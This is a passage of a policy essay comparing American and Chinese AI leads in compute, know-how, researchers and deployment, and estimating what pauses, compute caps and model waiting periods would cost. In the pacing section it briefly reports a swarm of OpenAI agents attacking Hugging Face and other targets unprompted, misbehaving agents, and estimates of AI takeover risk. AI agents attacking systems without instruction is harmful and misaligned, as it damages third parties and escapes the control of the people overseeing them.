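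Small models connect the two loops. A factory that inspects parts by camera can adapt a small open model to its production line and run it on modest hardware instead of using a frontier model. Nvidia researchers cited by Luong estimate that small models cost 10 to 30 times less to run than frontier ones. American export controls on advanced chips therefore do little to slow this kind of deployment.

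The evidence for the digital loop is fairly strong, since downloads and adapted models are public. The physical loop is more speculative. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong that used AI inspection to cut equipment repair rates by 20% and save about $140,000 a year. The factory benefited, but the example doesn't show that its data improved a later model. Companies may also keep such data to themselves. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, has called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered".

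Open release also gives much of the benefit to other countries. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, so an American company gains from Chinese research without paying for a proprietary model.

### Heim's AI workers

Lennart Heim made the case for compute a year before Chan's testimony. In the RAND commentary, Heim compares AI systems to remote employees whose number depends on how many chips a country has to run them. With roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could field about ten times as many AI workers, in fields from drug discovery to logistics. On this view a compute lead is also a latent deployment lead. (The commentary's own chart gives the United States 77% of compute and China 12%, which is closer to six to one.)

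The argument establishes a ceiling. The amount of AI work a country actually runs depends on three other things:

AI work = compute × share of compute serving users × utilisation / compute per task

Suppose country A has ten times country B's compute but reserves a larger share of it for research. B's models need half as much compute per task. The last column shows what happens if B also leaves many of its chips idle.

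| | A | B | B with idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Share serving users | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Utilisation | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| Compute per task | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AI work | 2.4 | 0.72 | 0.3 |
| A's lead | | 3.3 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

In this example with invented inputs, country A's tenfold compute lead becomes a 3.3-fold lead in AI work, or an eightfold lead if country B's chips sit idle. So a planner shouldn't use the compute ratio as an estimate of the deployment lead.

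Organisations may also have too little for the AI workers to do. If A's firms could find useful tasks for only one unit of AI work, A's lead over B in the middle column would fall to 1.4 to 1, and extra chips wouldn't help. Executives' AI use of 1.5 hours a week suggests that many firms are still in this position. Before they could use more AI work, these firms would have to reorganise jobs, connect their data and decide who is responsible for mistakes, which is the slow process that Ding describes.

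But the ceiling could soon matter much more. An agent that works around the clock runs for 168 hours a week, more than a hundred times as long as the average executive uses AI. It can also start work without a person typing a question. In software, the change can happen quickly. On GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code, pull requests (proposed changes to code) associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026, according to Microsoft. That count is worldwide, so it doesn't measure either country's share.

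Heim's claim therefore works better as a forecast than as a measure of present deployment. It is most convincing for software and research, where agents need little besides a computer. In factories and hospitals, where someone has to change equipment or procedures, a tenfold compute lead will probably take much longer to produce a deployment lead.

### American chips serving Chinese models

Heim's argument also depends on a country's chips running its own models. Bresnick and two co-authors describe how open weights allow one country's chips to run another country's models. American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than half the cloud market. Yet at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. American firms such as Together AI and Fireworks also run Chinese models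 on American chips for their customers.

China couldn't supply this service with its own hardware, because it can't make enough advanced chips even for its own companies. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, foreign providers supply the chips and electricity, so China's shortage of compute doesn't limit how widely other countries use Chinese models.

For example, suppose American-designed chips in third countries do 100 units of AI work, of which 30 run Chinese models, and Chinese chips there do another five units, all with Chinese models. American-designed chips do about 95% of the work, but Chinese models account for a third of it (35 of 105 units). A government needs the hardware share to know who profits from chips and the model share to know whose models people depend on.

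The November 2026 rule on remote access probably won't have much effect on this, because an American provider that downloads a Chinese model and sells access to it is not a Chinese customer. Bresnick and colleagues argue that such use brings Chinese developers revenue as well as influence. The revenue may be modest where providers can run the weights for free, since the customer's money goes mainly to the American host and its chip supplier.

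### The safety interests that rest on deployment

Defence against AI-enabled attacks depends more on deployment than on having the best model. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos found software flaws that human experts had missed, and predicts that China will develop comparable technology. A country that gets such a model first has a few months to find and repair its own weaknesses. If 1,000 hospitals run the same faulty program and only 300 install the repair in that time, the other 700 remain exposed, however large the developer's lead. The speed at which hospitals, banks and power companies fix known flaws is therefore a much better measure here than national adoption rates.

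Deployment also pays for compute. JPMorganChase cites an estimate that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025, and says that the productivity gains meant to justify the investment have not yet appeared in the wider economy. If customers decided that AI wasn't worth its price, developers would buy fewer chips, and the country's compute lead would gradually shrink.

Influence over third countries depends mostly on whose models they use. Chan says tests have found Chinese models weaker than American ones at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. If a hospital system in a third country runs a Chinese open model, a safety standard that binds only American developers won't protect it. The chip provider has some influence too, but users can move downloaded weights to another host.

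A lead in deployment also makes it harder to stop using AI. A firm whose staff use a chatbot for an hour or two a week could manage without it tomorrow, but one that has replaced its customer service department with agents would first have to hire and train people, which could take months. Pacing avoids most of this disruption because existing models keep running. But if a government had to switch off a model already in use, perhaps because it had proved dangerous, the country that relied on it most would lose the most.

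## How far the leads can drift apart

The American lead is more than two years in compute, perhaps two months in know-how and close to zero in the share of people using AI. The table lists the estimates from the previous four sections and adds the capability gap, which results from all four dimensions.

| | Unit | US to China | Time equivalent | Uncertainty | How fast it could be lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
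| Compute | B300-equivalents, end of 2026 | 8 or 11 to 1 | 2.3 to 2.6 years | 6 to 18 to 1 for the top five developers | Years |
| Know-how | Capability per unit of compute | 1.4 to 1 | 2 months | 0.7 to 2.2 to 1, so China may be ahead | Days, if stolen |
| Researchers | Top researchers by place of work | US ahead in 2022, current ratio unknown | Not meaningful | The leader changes with the definition | Months or years |
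| Deployment | Share of people using generative AI | About 1 to 1 | 0 to 7 months | Up to 2 to 1 in Microsoft's data | Years |
| Capability gap | Months between equally able models | | 5 to 7 months | 4 to 9 months | Days if weights are stolen, about 3 months if only methods are |

The know-how row assumes a seven-month capability gap and a 3.5-fold edge in training compute. It is the least certain row.

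### How fast each lead could go

A lead in know-how can disappear fastest, because a thief can copy in days what a lab took years to learn. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could take most of it overnight through theft or distillation. Stolen methods don't help immediately, though, since the thief still has to train a model with them. They may also be less useful to a thief with fewer chips, because many methods help large training runs most, as Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

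Researchers leave one at a time, so a country usually loses them over years. A sudden change in visa or travel rules could shorten that to months.

Chips can't be copied over the internet, so a compute lead shrinks only when the rival's stock of chips grows at a faster rate. If the United States added no chips and China's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold lead would last two and a half years. Rhodium Group models less extreme cases, comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. If the United States lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, the ratio peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls to either 5 to 1 or 3 to 1 by 2030, depending on how well Chinese chip production goes. If it enforces strict controls, the ratio reaches 12 to 1 in 2027 and then either rises to 17 to 1 or falls to 5 to 1. At 2.5-fold annual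 growth, a fall from 7 to 1 to 3 to 1 would shorten the US lead by about 11 months over three years.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American compute lead fragile because of limits on grid capacity and permits. These limits would slow new construction, but the existing data centres would keep running.

Estimates of the compute lead can change much faster than the lead itself. In December 2026, *No Red Flags*, by Nanos, Patel and Sherman, reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At the power efficiency of a new American site, that would be up to 960,000 H100-equivalents, well above Epoch AI's median of 660,000 for smuggling through 2025. A revised estimate alone could cause a plan that needs at least an eightfold lead to fail.

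A lead in deployment lasts because a rival's firms need years to reorganise their work.

### What ties them together

Compute helps produce know-how because researchers test their ideas on chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. Revenue from deployment in turn pays for compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to work more slowly than the one in which better AI speeds up AI research.

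Some important methods, however, took very little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that developing the Transformer took 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 could do in a little over a day. FlashAttention, a faster way of running part of a Transformer, took about 16 times as many. A country short of chips can still make major discoveries, although testing whether they work at the frontier takes far more compute.

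Leaks keep one country's know-how from getting far ahead of another's, but nothing similar limits a lead in chips. This is the main reason a large compute lead can exist alongside a capability gap of a few months. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* makes this argument to defend a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028. The group thinks leaks also explain why the big developers in both countries are within about a year of each other.

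The scenario also depends on how each country divides its chips. AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%. But the American chips were spread over many companies, and even Google had only about 15% of the world total. In the scenario, China pools most of its chips into one project with 10% of world compute, while the leading American company has 15 to 20%. The fivefold national lead thus shrinks to a lead of 1.5 to 2 times between the competing projects.

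CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also argues that concentration matters more than national totals, but predicts that pooling will stop working if a single frontier model needs millions of chips by 2030. A government that forces rival companies to pool their chips may also lose the benefit of several teams trying different ideas.

### From compute to research speed

A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack suggests that this may make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Speed rises less than compute because two teams working at once may try the same idea, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished.

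If speed equals compute raised to a fixed power, these two numbers give the exponent:

exponent = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 = 0.51

Research speed therefore grows roughly with the square root of compute. On this rule, doubling a lab's chips makes its research about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling its research speed takes almost four times as many chips.

The estimate assumes that both labs spend the same share of their compute on research, that their researchers are equally good, and that the same exponent holds for all sizes of lead. It applies only at equal capability, because a lab that is ahead has already used up some of the easier ideas.

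Other assumptions about research give very different speeds for the same 3.5-fold edge. Two of the rows below use a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli applied to Anthropic's acceleration:

| Assumption | Research speed |
|---|---|
| Researchers are the only bottleneck | 1.0 |
| Greenblatt's formula, with equal research labour | 1.8 |
| Parrack's estimate | 1.9 |
| Greenblatt's formula, with 3.5 times the research labour too | 3.5 |

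Greenblatt's formula multiplies labour^0.55 by research compute^0.45. If two labs have the same staff but one has 3.5 times the compute, its speed advantage is 3.5^0.45, or about 1.8. But once AI agents do the research, extra chips provide labour as well as experiments. Both terms then grow with compute, and because the exponents add up to one, the speed advantage equals the compute advantage.

Economists don't yet know how easily compute and labour can replace each other in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that the two were strong substitutes in one model. In another, which accounted for the growing amount of compute that frontier-scale experiments need, more labour was nearly useless without more compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that compute alone limits algorithmic progress.

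AI Futures Project also expects compute to limit research, and concludes that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in human talent would hardly matter. It bases this on a model in which a thousandfold increase in research talent, with compute held fixed, makes progress only 25 times as fast. But that result implies an exponent of about 0.47, at which four times the talent makes research 1.9 times as fast, the same speedup Parrack expects from the American compute edge. With diminishing returns, the first fourfold increase would probably speed up research even more. The group is more convincing when it doubts that China has such an advantage at all, since American labs recruit from the whole world.

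A planner could reasonably use 1.9 for now, with a range from about 1.4 to 3.5. The low end applies if the leader uses much of its extra compute to serve customers, and the high end if AI agents take over most research.

### Why the gap hasn't kept growing

The United States' lead has averaged seven months by Epoch AI's measure. A lab that is 1.9 times as fast as its rival should gain 0.9 months of lead every month. If the United States had gained lead at that rate since early 2023, it would be more than three years ahead.

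Weak measurement can't explain such a large difference. Estimates of the gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from two to ten months, and American labs may hold back their best models for a few months, but a three-year gap would show up on any of these tests.

Duplicated work among American labs doesn't explain it either. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all use chips to solve the same problems, so the country gets less from its ninefold lead than one lab with all the chips would. But Parrack's calculation compares one American lab with one Chinese lab, so it already excludes other American companies' chips.

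Much of the answer is that 0.9 months per month applies only while the two labs are level. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a standard equation for how technology improves:

rate of progress ∝ research effort^λ × technology level^(1 − β)

Here λ is below one if parallel work overlaps, and a positive β means that each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. Suppose that two labs' research effort consists only of compute, λ is 0.51, both labs' compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and the leader always has 3.5 times as much as the other. The table shows how far ahead in know-how the leader would be if the labs started level and neither copied the other.

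| Time since the labs were level | Lead if the leader gains 0.9 months every month | Lead if ideas get harder to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 months | 7 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 11 months |
| 3 years | 32 months | 13 months |
| Long run | No limit | 16 months |

The lead stops growing at 16 months because that is how far behind the follower is in compute (ln 3.5 / ln 2.5 = 1.37 years). The follower has as much compute as the leader had 16 months ago, so it makes the discoveries the leader was making then. A constant compute ratio therefore produces a constant lag, whatever the exponent. This supports Epoch AI's tentative explanation that the capability gap has stayed steady because the gap in total compute has too. However, Epoch AI lacks good data on total compute budgets and finds that the gap in training compute has grown somewhat.

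Sixteen months is still about twice the measured gap. Compute used to serve users could account for part of the difference. If the American lab used 40% of its compute for research and the Chinese lab used 70%, the American lab's edge in research compute would be 3.5 × 40 / 70, or 2, and the long-run lag would fall to nine months. I invented these shares because companies don't publish theirs.

Copying probably accounts for most of the rest. When a Chinese developer trains on an American model's outputs or reconstructs its methods, it skips some of the work that would otherwise keep it behind. *America First* suggests that if Chinese progress depends on American releases in this way, slowing the American frontier would slow both countries. It calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models, but nobody has published such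 a measure.

New restrictions will partly test how much copying matters. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that in November 2026 Washington and the American labs moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time, and pictures the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months. If the gap widens in 2027, copying will look more important. But the same measures also reduce China's compute, so a wider gap alone won't show which loss caused it. Comparing Chinese developers that lost access to American outputs but kept their chips with those that lost both would provide better evidence.

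History is also a limited guide to Parrack's claim because the claim is partly a forecast. Parrack expects compute to speed up research more and more as AI improves, but for most of the period since 2023, AI agents were too weak to do much research.

### Whether self-improvement would make a compute lead decisive

The calculation above assumes that the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them. If recursive self-improvement reversed that, a small advantage in speed could become a very large advantage in capability.

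Suppose two labs start level and neither adds chips. The follower needs six months to double its algorithmic efficiency for the first time, and the leader, which works 1.9 times as fast, needs a little over three. The table shows the number of doublings after 15 months.

| | Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last | Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 3.7 | 13.4 |
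| Follower | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Leader's advantage | 2.7-fold | More than 1,000-fold |

In the second case, the leader would approach a runaway after about 16 months and the follower after 30. Physical limits would eventually stop the process, but the leader could reach them more than a year before the follower.

Rhodium Group describes two camps. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has limited time to use its compute lead as AI approaches full self-improvement. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 differ in whether the United States has defended that lead. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others see self-improvement as another step in AI's normal development, and think tighter controls would push China to become self-reliant sooner.

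The best argument for a decisive lead is that the known returns to AI research are already near the point where AI progress could keep accelerating with no more chips or human researchers. Tadepalli's paper identifies two things that must improve quickly enough for this to happen. AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks, or the remaining human work limits progress. It also has to do more work per unit of compute, or the same chips are spread over ever more tasks. Tadepalli scores each so that anything above one is fast enough, and gets 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency score means that each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed for the next doubling.

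Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain. The 95% interval for efficiency alone runs from 0.45 to 2.52. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments. If those chips limit research as much as Whitfill and Wu's second model implies, the conditions for an explosion are harder to meet.

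Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback more directly. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents arrived. If the frontier rises 14 points in a year, a 9% gain per point makes research 3.3 times as productive, compared with about seven times at the 15% threshold. They add that the effect has been growing recently, so it could soon approach the threshold.

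METR found that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed, which seems to support the decisive-lead view. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) offers another explanation. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and AI agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's similar jump came in late 2025. Each company's progress was roughly steady before and after its jump, which looks more like a single improvement in training methods than a feedback loop. METR had internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, so this doesn't refute METR's conclusion, but the public data fit both explanations.

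The best argument that the dimensions are only loosely linked is that a faster leader still has to keep its discoveries secret. In the runaway example, a follower that stole the leader's model in month 15 would gain ten doublings at once. Acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI becomes far better at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, but improves less at broader work. A lead in research would then add little to the lead in deployment.

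For now, the evidence suggests that the leads are only loosely linked, since the measured feedback is below the threshold and several years of unequal compute have produced only a modest capability gap. This could change within a year or two, and a capability gap measured in months would give little warning. If research ran at 25 times its normal speed, as in AI Futures Project's extreme case, a three-month lag would contain more than six years of progress at the normal speed. Planners who expect rapid self-improvement should therefore state the gap in ability as well as in months.

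### Why combined scorecards mislead

Morgan Stanley's nine-factor scorecard gives China 73 points and the United States 72. The near tie suggests that neither country has an advantage large enough to affect planning, even though one has several times as much compute as the other.

The result depends on the weights, as it does with Ding's index, and here the weights are equal. If the United States leads by three points on any one factor, counting that factor twice turns a one-point overall deficit into a two-point lead.

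Adding up points also assumes that strength in one factor makes up for weakness in another. That may be roughly true of labour and compute in research, but a country with no chips can't train a model, however much electricity it has. A points scale can also hide the size of a lead, because a ninefold advantage in chips might appear as nine points against six.

Consider an invented scorecard for the four dimensions:

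| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 9 | 3 |
| Know-how | 6 | 6 |
| Researchers | 5 | 6 |
| Deployment | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 24 |

Country A is far ahead if the task is running a very large number of AI agents next year, but country B is far ahead if the task is getting thousands of hospitals to install a security fix quickly. The tied totals don't help with either decision, and a better set of weights wouldn't fix this because each decision needs different weights.

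## Which lead pays for a pause or slowdown

A country that stops frontier research loses up to a month of its capability lead for every month of the pause. Whether it can regain that time afterwards depends mainly on compute. But most proposals for a slowdown would stop much less than all research, and they would use up different parts of the lead.

### What would stop

| What stops | What continues | What it spends |
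|---|---|---|
| All frontier research | Buying chips and running existing models | The capability gap and the lead in know-how |
| One training run | Experiments and all other training | A little of the capability gap |
| Part of the compute used for research | Research at a lower speed | The compute lead, as far as it speeds up research |
| Use of a new model to help build the next | Research with the previous model | The extra research labour the new model would supply |
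| Release of a finished model | Research, including use of the model inside the company | The deployment lead and revenue |

According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the simplest way to enforce a full halt is to make companies spend all their compute on serving customers. The country's deployment lead could then grow while its lead in models shrank. Companies could partly get around this rule by generating training data in advance, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

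A cap on research compute is milder. In the sample disclosure by Larsen and Dean, the share of compute spent on making models more capable falls from 64% to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. If a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart made this change while the Chinese lab kept spending 64%, the American lab would have 3.5 × 19 / 64, or 1.04, times as much research compute. The cap would therefore eliminate nearly all of the American lab's advantage in research speed.

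The lead would shrink under this cap even though both sides would have equal research compute. According to the formula in the previous section, in which ideas get harder to find, a seven-month lead would fall to about four and a half months after a year. Under the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose, it would fall to just under four months. A full halt would eliminate the lead in seven months if the rival kept its pace.

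IFP would make the shift of compute conditional. A government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. A company would have a reason to move compute and staff elsewhere, for example into new applications, only once it crossed that threshold, so the policy would not reduce the lead before then.

How much a waiting period reduces a national lead depends on who can use the new model in the meantime. If customers can use it while its developer's own researchers can't, a foreign lab with an account could use it for research before the developer does. AI Futures Project counts early public access as an advantage because it gives society more time to respond. But a government worried about its lead might prefer to make everyone wait.

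Of the ways to slow down, delaying release sacrifices the least know-how. The country would appear to lose ground in tests of public models, but its real position would not change, and rivals would have to wait longer to train on the new model's outputs. Developers would lose revenue, however, and eventually have fewer chips as a result.

### From a two-year lead to a six-week delay

The older case for a pause treats the lead as time that can be used for safety work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case to ChinaTalk soon after DeepSeek-R1 came out in early 2025. Amodei suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. In an even race, it would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would dominate it, and Amodei saw no good options in that position. Export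 controls were supposed to lengthen the lead. A country can also get further ahead by accelerating, but then it has less time to be careful.

This example assumes much more time to spare than the United States has. The actual gap is five to seven months, so a six-month halt would leave the United States about a month ahead at best. The American compute lead is equivalent to more than two years, but a country can't convert chips directly into a longer pause and can only use them to do research faster before or after it.

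By September 2026 Amodei had changed his reason for slowing down and his idea of how to do it. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two causes for the change. AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

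The essay proposes "pacing", in which companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. This doesn't mean halting training. The plan has three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment.

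In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei still describes stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

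Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would postpone it further if necessary, had paused model launches, and would try a 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier. The company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

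*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One reader asked whether the pause was real or just a normal gap between training runs. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a lot to give up if the pause were only for show.

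Anthropic's delay mostly reduces its own lead over OpenAI and Google. The national lead depends on the best American model, so it may not shrink at all while the other companies keep training. If all of these companies had delayed everything by six weeks, the country would have lost up to a quarter of a five- or six-month lead. A voluntary delay by one company is therefore a poor test of whether the country can slow down without losing too much of its lead.

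### How much delay each measure buys

AI Futures Project has estimated how far these measures would push back two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best humans at AI research and so automates it fully. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median delays:

| Waiting period | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
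|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic's six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because researchers would keep finding better methods during the six weeks, and the postponed run could use them.

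A two-week waiting period can delay a later milestone by four weeks because it applies to every new model. Each model arrives a little late, so it also starts helping to develop the next one late. But the delay doesn't grow very much, because researchers always have the previous model to work with. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same AI Futures model for a different milestone, superintelligence, and found that a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he wants.

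The estimates for the longer wait may overstate its effect, because Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could avoid much of the wait by upgrading its research model in many small steps, unless the regulator added the steps together.

The agreement between the two sets of figures is weak support, since both come from one model. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes one of the model's main assumptions, so that AI improves much more slowly at judging whether a result has real value outside the test that produced it. Top-Expert-Dominating AI then arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. That 20-month difference is at least four times as long as any delay in the table. A planner can use the model to compare measures but shouldn't trust its dates.

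A cap on research compute has a larger estimated effect. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI research accelerating itself very rapidly) by about a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. A cap slows research at once, while a waiting period has more effect later, when new models do more of the research. Ideally, elifland and romeo would use both.

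### A three-month pause, worked through

Suppose the United States leads China by seven months in capability and stops all frontier research for three months. If China continues at its usual pace, the lead falls to four months. If American research then restarts at 1.9 times China's speed, the United States gains 0.9 months of lead each month, so it needs 3 / 0.9, or about 3.3 months, to get back to seven. If the two countries worked at the same speed, the lead would stay at four months.

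| American research speed, relative to China's | Time to regain three months |
|---|---|
| 3.5 (AI agents do most of the research) | 1.2 months |
| 1.9 (Parrack's estimate) | 3.3 months |
| 1.4 (more of the extra compute serves customers) | 7.5 months |
| 1.0 (no speed advantage) | Never |

A country with a large gap over its rivals but no advantage in compute can pause once, because the pause uses up the gap. If it also has much more compute than they do, it can rebuild the gap and pause again.

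The estimate of 3.3 months for the recovery is optimistic, because the 1.9 figure applies only to labs of equal capability and the American labs would still be ahead after the pause. Under the previous section's formula, the recovery takes nearly six months. It could take longer if China kept copying.

An American pause can also slow China if China relies on copying American work, which makes the lead last longer. AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because so much Chinese progress comes from American outputs and algorithms. At the midpoint of that range, China would take 12 months to make six months of progress, half its usual pace. At that rate, a seven-month lead would last 14 months.

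That half pace may not hold for a short pause. When the pause began, Chinese developers could still copy everything that American companies had already released, and might keep their usual pace for months. They would slow down only as they ran out of material. So a three-month pause would probably use up close to three months of lead, while a ten-month pause might use up much less than ten.

The starting gap is uncertain too. If it is really four months, the pause leaves one, and if it is nine, the pause leaves six. The government also needs time to react if China moves faster than expected:

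longest safe pause = gap − time to notice − time to produce a new model

With a seven-month gap, one month to notice and three months to train, the longest safe pause is three months, and with a four-month gap it is zero. A government could shorten the training time by keeping the next run fully prepared, though preparing it involves some of the research that the pause is meant to stop.

### Why Forethought thinks the United States can afford it

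Avi Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the American compute lead makes pacing feasible. The United States could give up part of its research lead to work on safety, then match China's speed with a fraction of its compute. With 3.5 times as many chips as its Chinese counterpart, a leading American lab could keep pace by devoting about 29% as large a share of them to research. Alternatively, the United States could use twice as much compute for research as China and still slowly extend its lead.

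Parrack also doubts that pacing would slow the country down much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and it has had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A company that worked more steadily might avoid some of these problems. This is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody can observe how OpenAI would have done at a slower pace.

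The remaining compute would go mostly to deployment. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and China puts half of its compute into research. If only one American lab matches that amount, the United States has 8.5 units left and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American labs each used half a unit, the ratio would be 15 to 1, still higher than the original 9 to 1.

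Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail, one of which is that China pools its chips and the United States can't. Parrack's answer is partly that each American frontier lab could match even half of all China's compute with a small fraction of its own. This seems too optimistic. In AI Futures Project's scenario from the previous section, an American company has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as a pooled Chinese project. The company's research would be just 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, so it would need between seven months and more than a year to regain three months of lead. A short pause would still be possible if China pooled its chips, but a second one would be much harder.

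The more serious danger is that export controls could fail while the United States was slowing down. If the national US-to-China compute ratio fell from 9:1 to 3:1 and the leading labs' edge shrank in proportion, from 3.5 to about 1.2, American research would be only 8% faster than Chinese research. Regaining three months of lead would then take about three years. Amodei's plan accordingly combines pacing with strict export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other means of slowing China down. A government that relaxed controls and paused research in the same year would reduce its lead while giving up the means of restoring it.

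Parrack's last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. AI Futures Project, responding to the same worry, says American companies could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That works only if someone notices in time, and the best Chinese model may be unreleased. A cap is safer than a full halt because a lab that still does research at China's pace keeps its teams and training systems running, and can return to full speed by moving chips from customers back to research.

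Parrack's argument supports a short halt or a moderate cap, provided the compute lead lasts. It doesn't show that the United States could stop for as long as safety might require.

### Whether any lead is long enough

Lifland and AI Futures Project agree that the American lead leaves some room to slow down, but they think the lead is far too short, because reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. They don't expect anyone to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI helping on the research. On this view, no part of the lead gives the United States enough time, and it should pause as soon as possible and try to get an agreement with China.

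Even the year or two that Amodei hopes for is longer than the measured gap. The United States could get that much time only if it slowed research without stopping, or if China also slowed down, either by choice or because it had nothing to copy. The two sides disagree most about how hard alignment is. If careful engineering and a moderate delay are enough, as Amodei believes, the lead provides a useful part of the time needed. If alignment needs a decade of basic research, a few extra months would make little difference to the outcome, though they could still help a government prepare for an agreement.

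AI Futures Project still favours a domestic slowdown. For illustration, it assumes a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed, and about 40% with strict domestic rules that keep the United States ahead of China. These figures are guesses, and the project says it is highly uncertain. If they are roughly right, a partial slowdown could be well worth having and still leave a risk that almost no one would accept in another industry.

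Hal Brands, a foreign-policy scholar, sets a different condition in the American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026). He argues that if the United States is considering pausing or pacing, it also has to get serious about ensuring that China shows restraint in return. This condition is hard to avoid for a long slowdown, because every month of Chinese progress narrows the US lead. A three-month pause that the United States can make up later doesn't need it. Requiring reciprocity for even the smallest steps would let Beijing veto measures that set the United States back very little.

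### What ordinary safety rules cost

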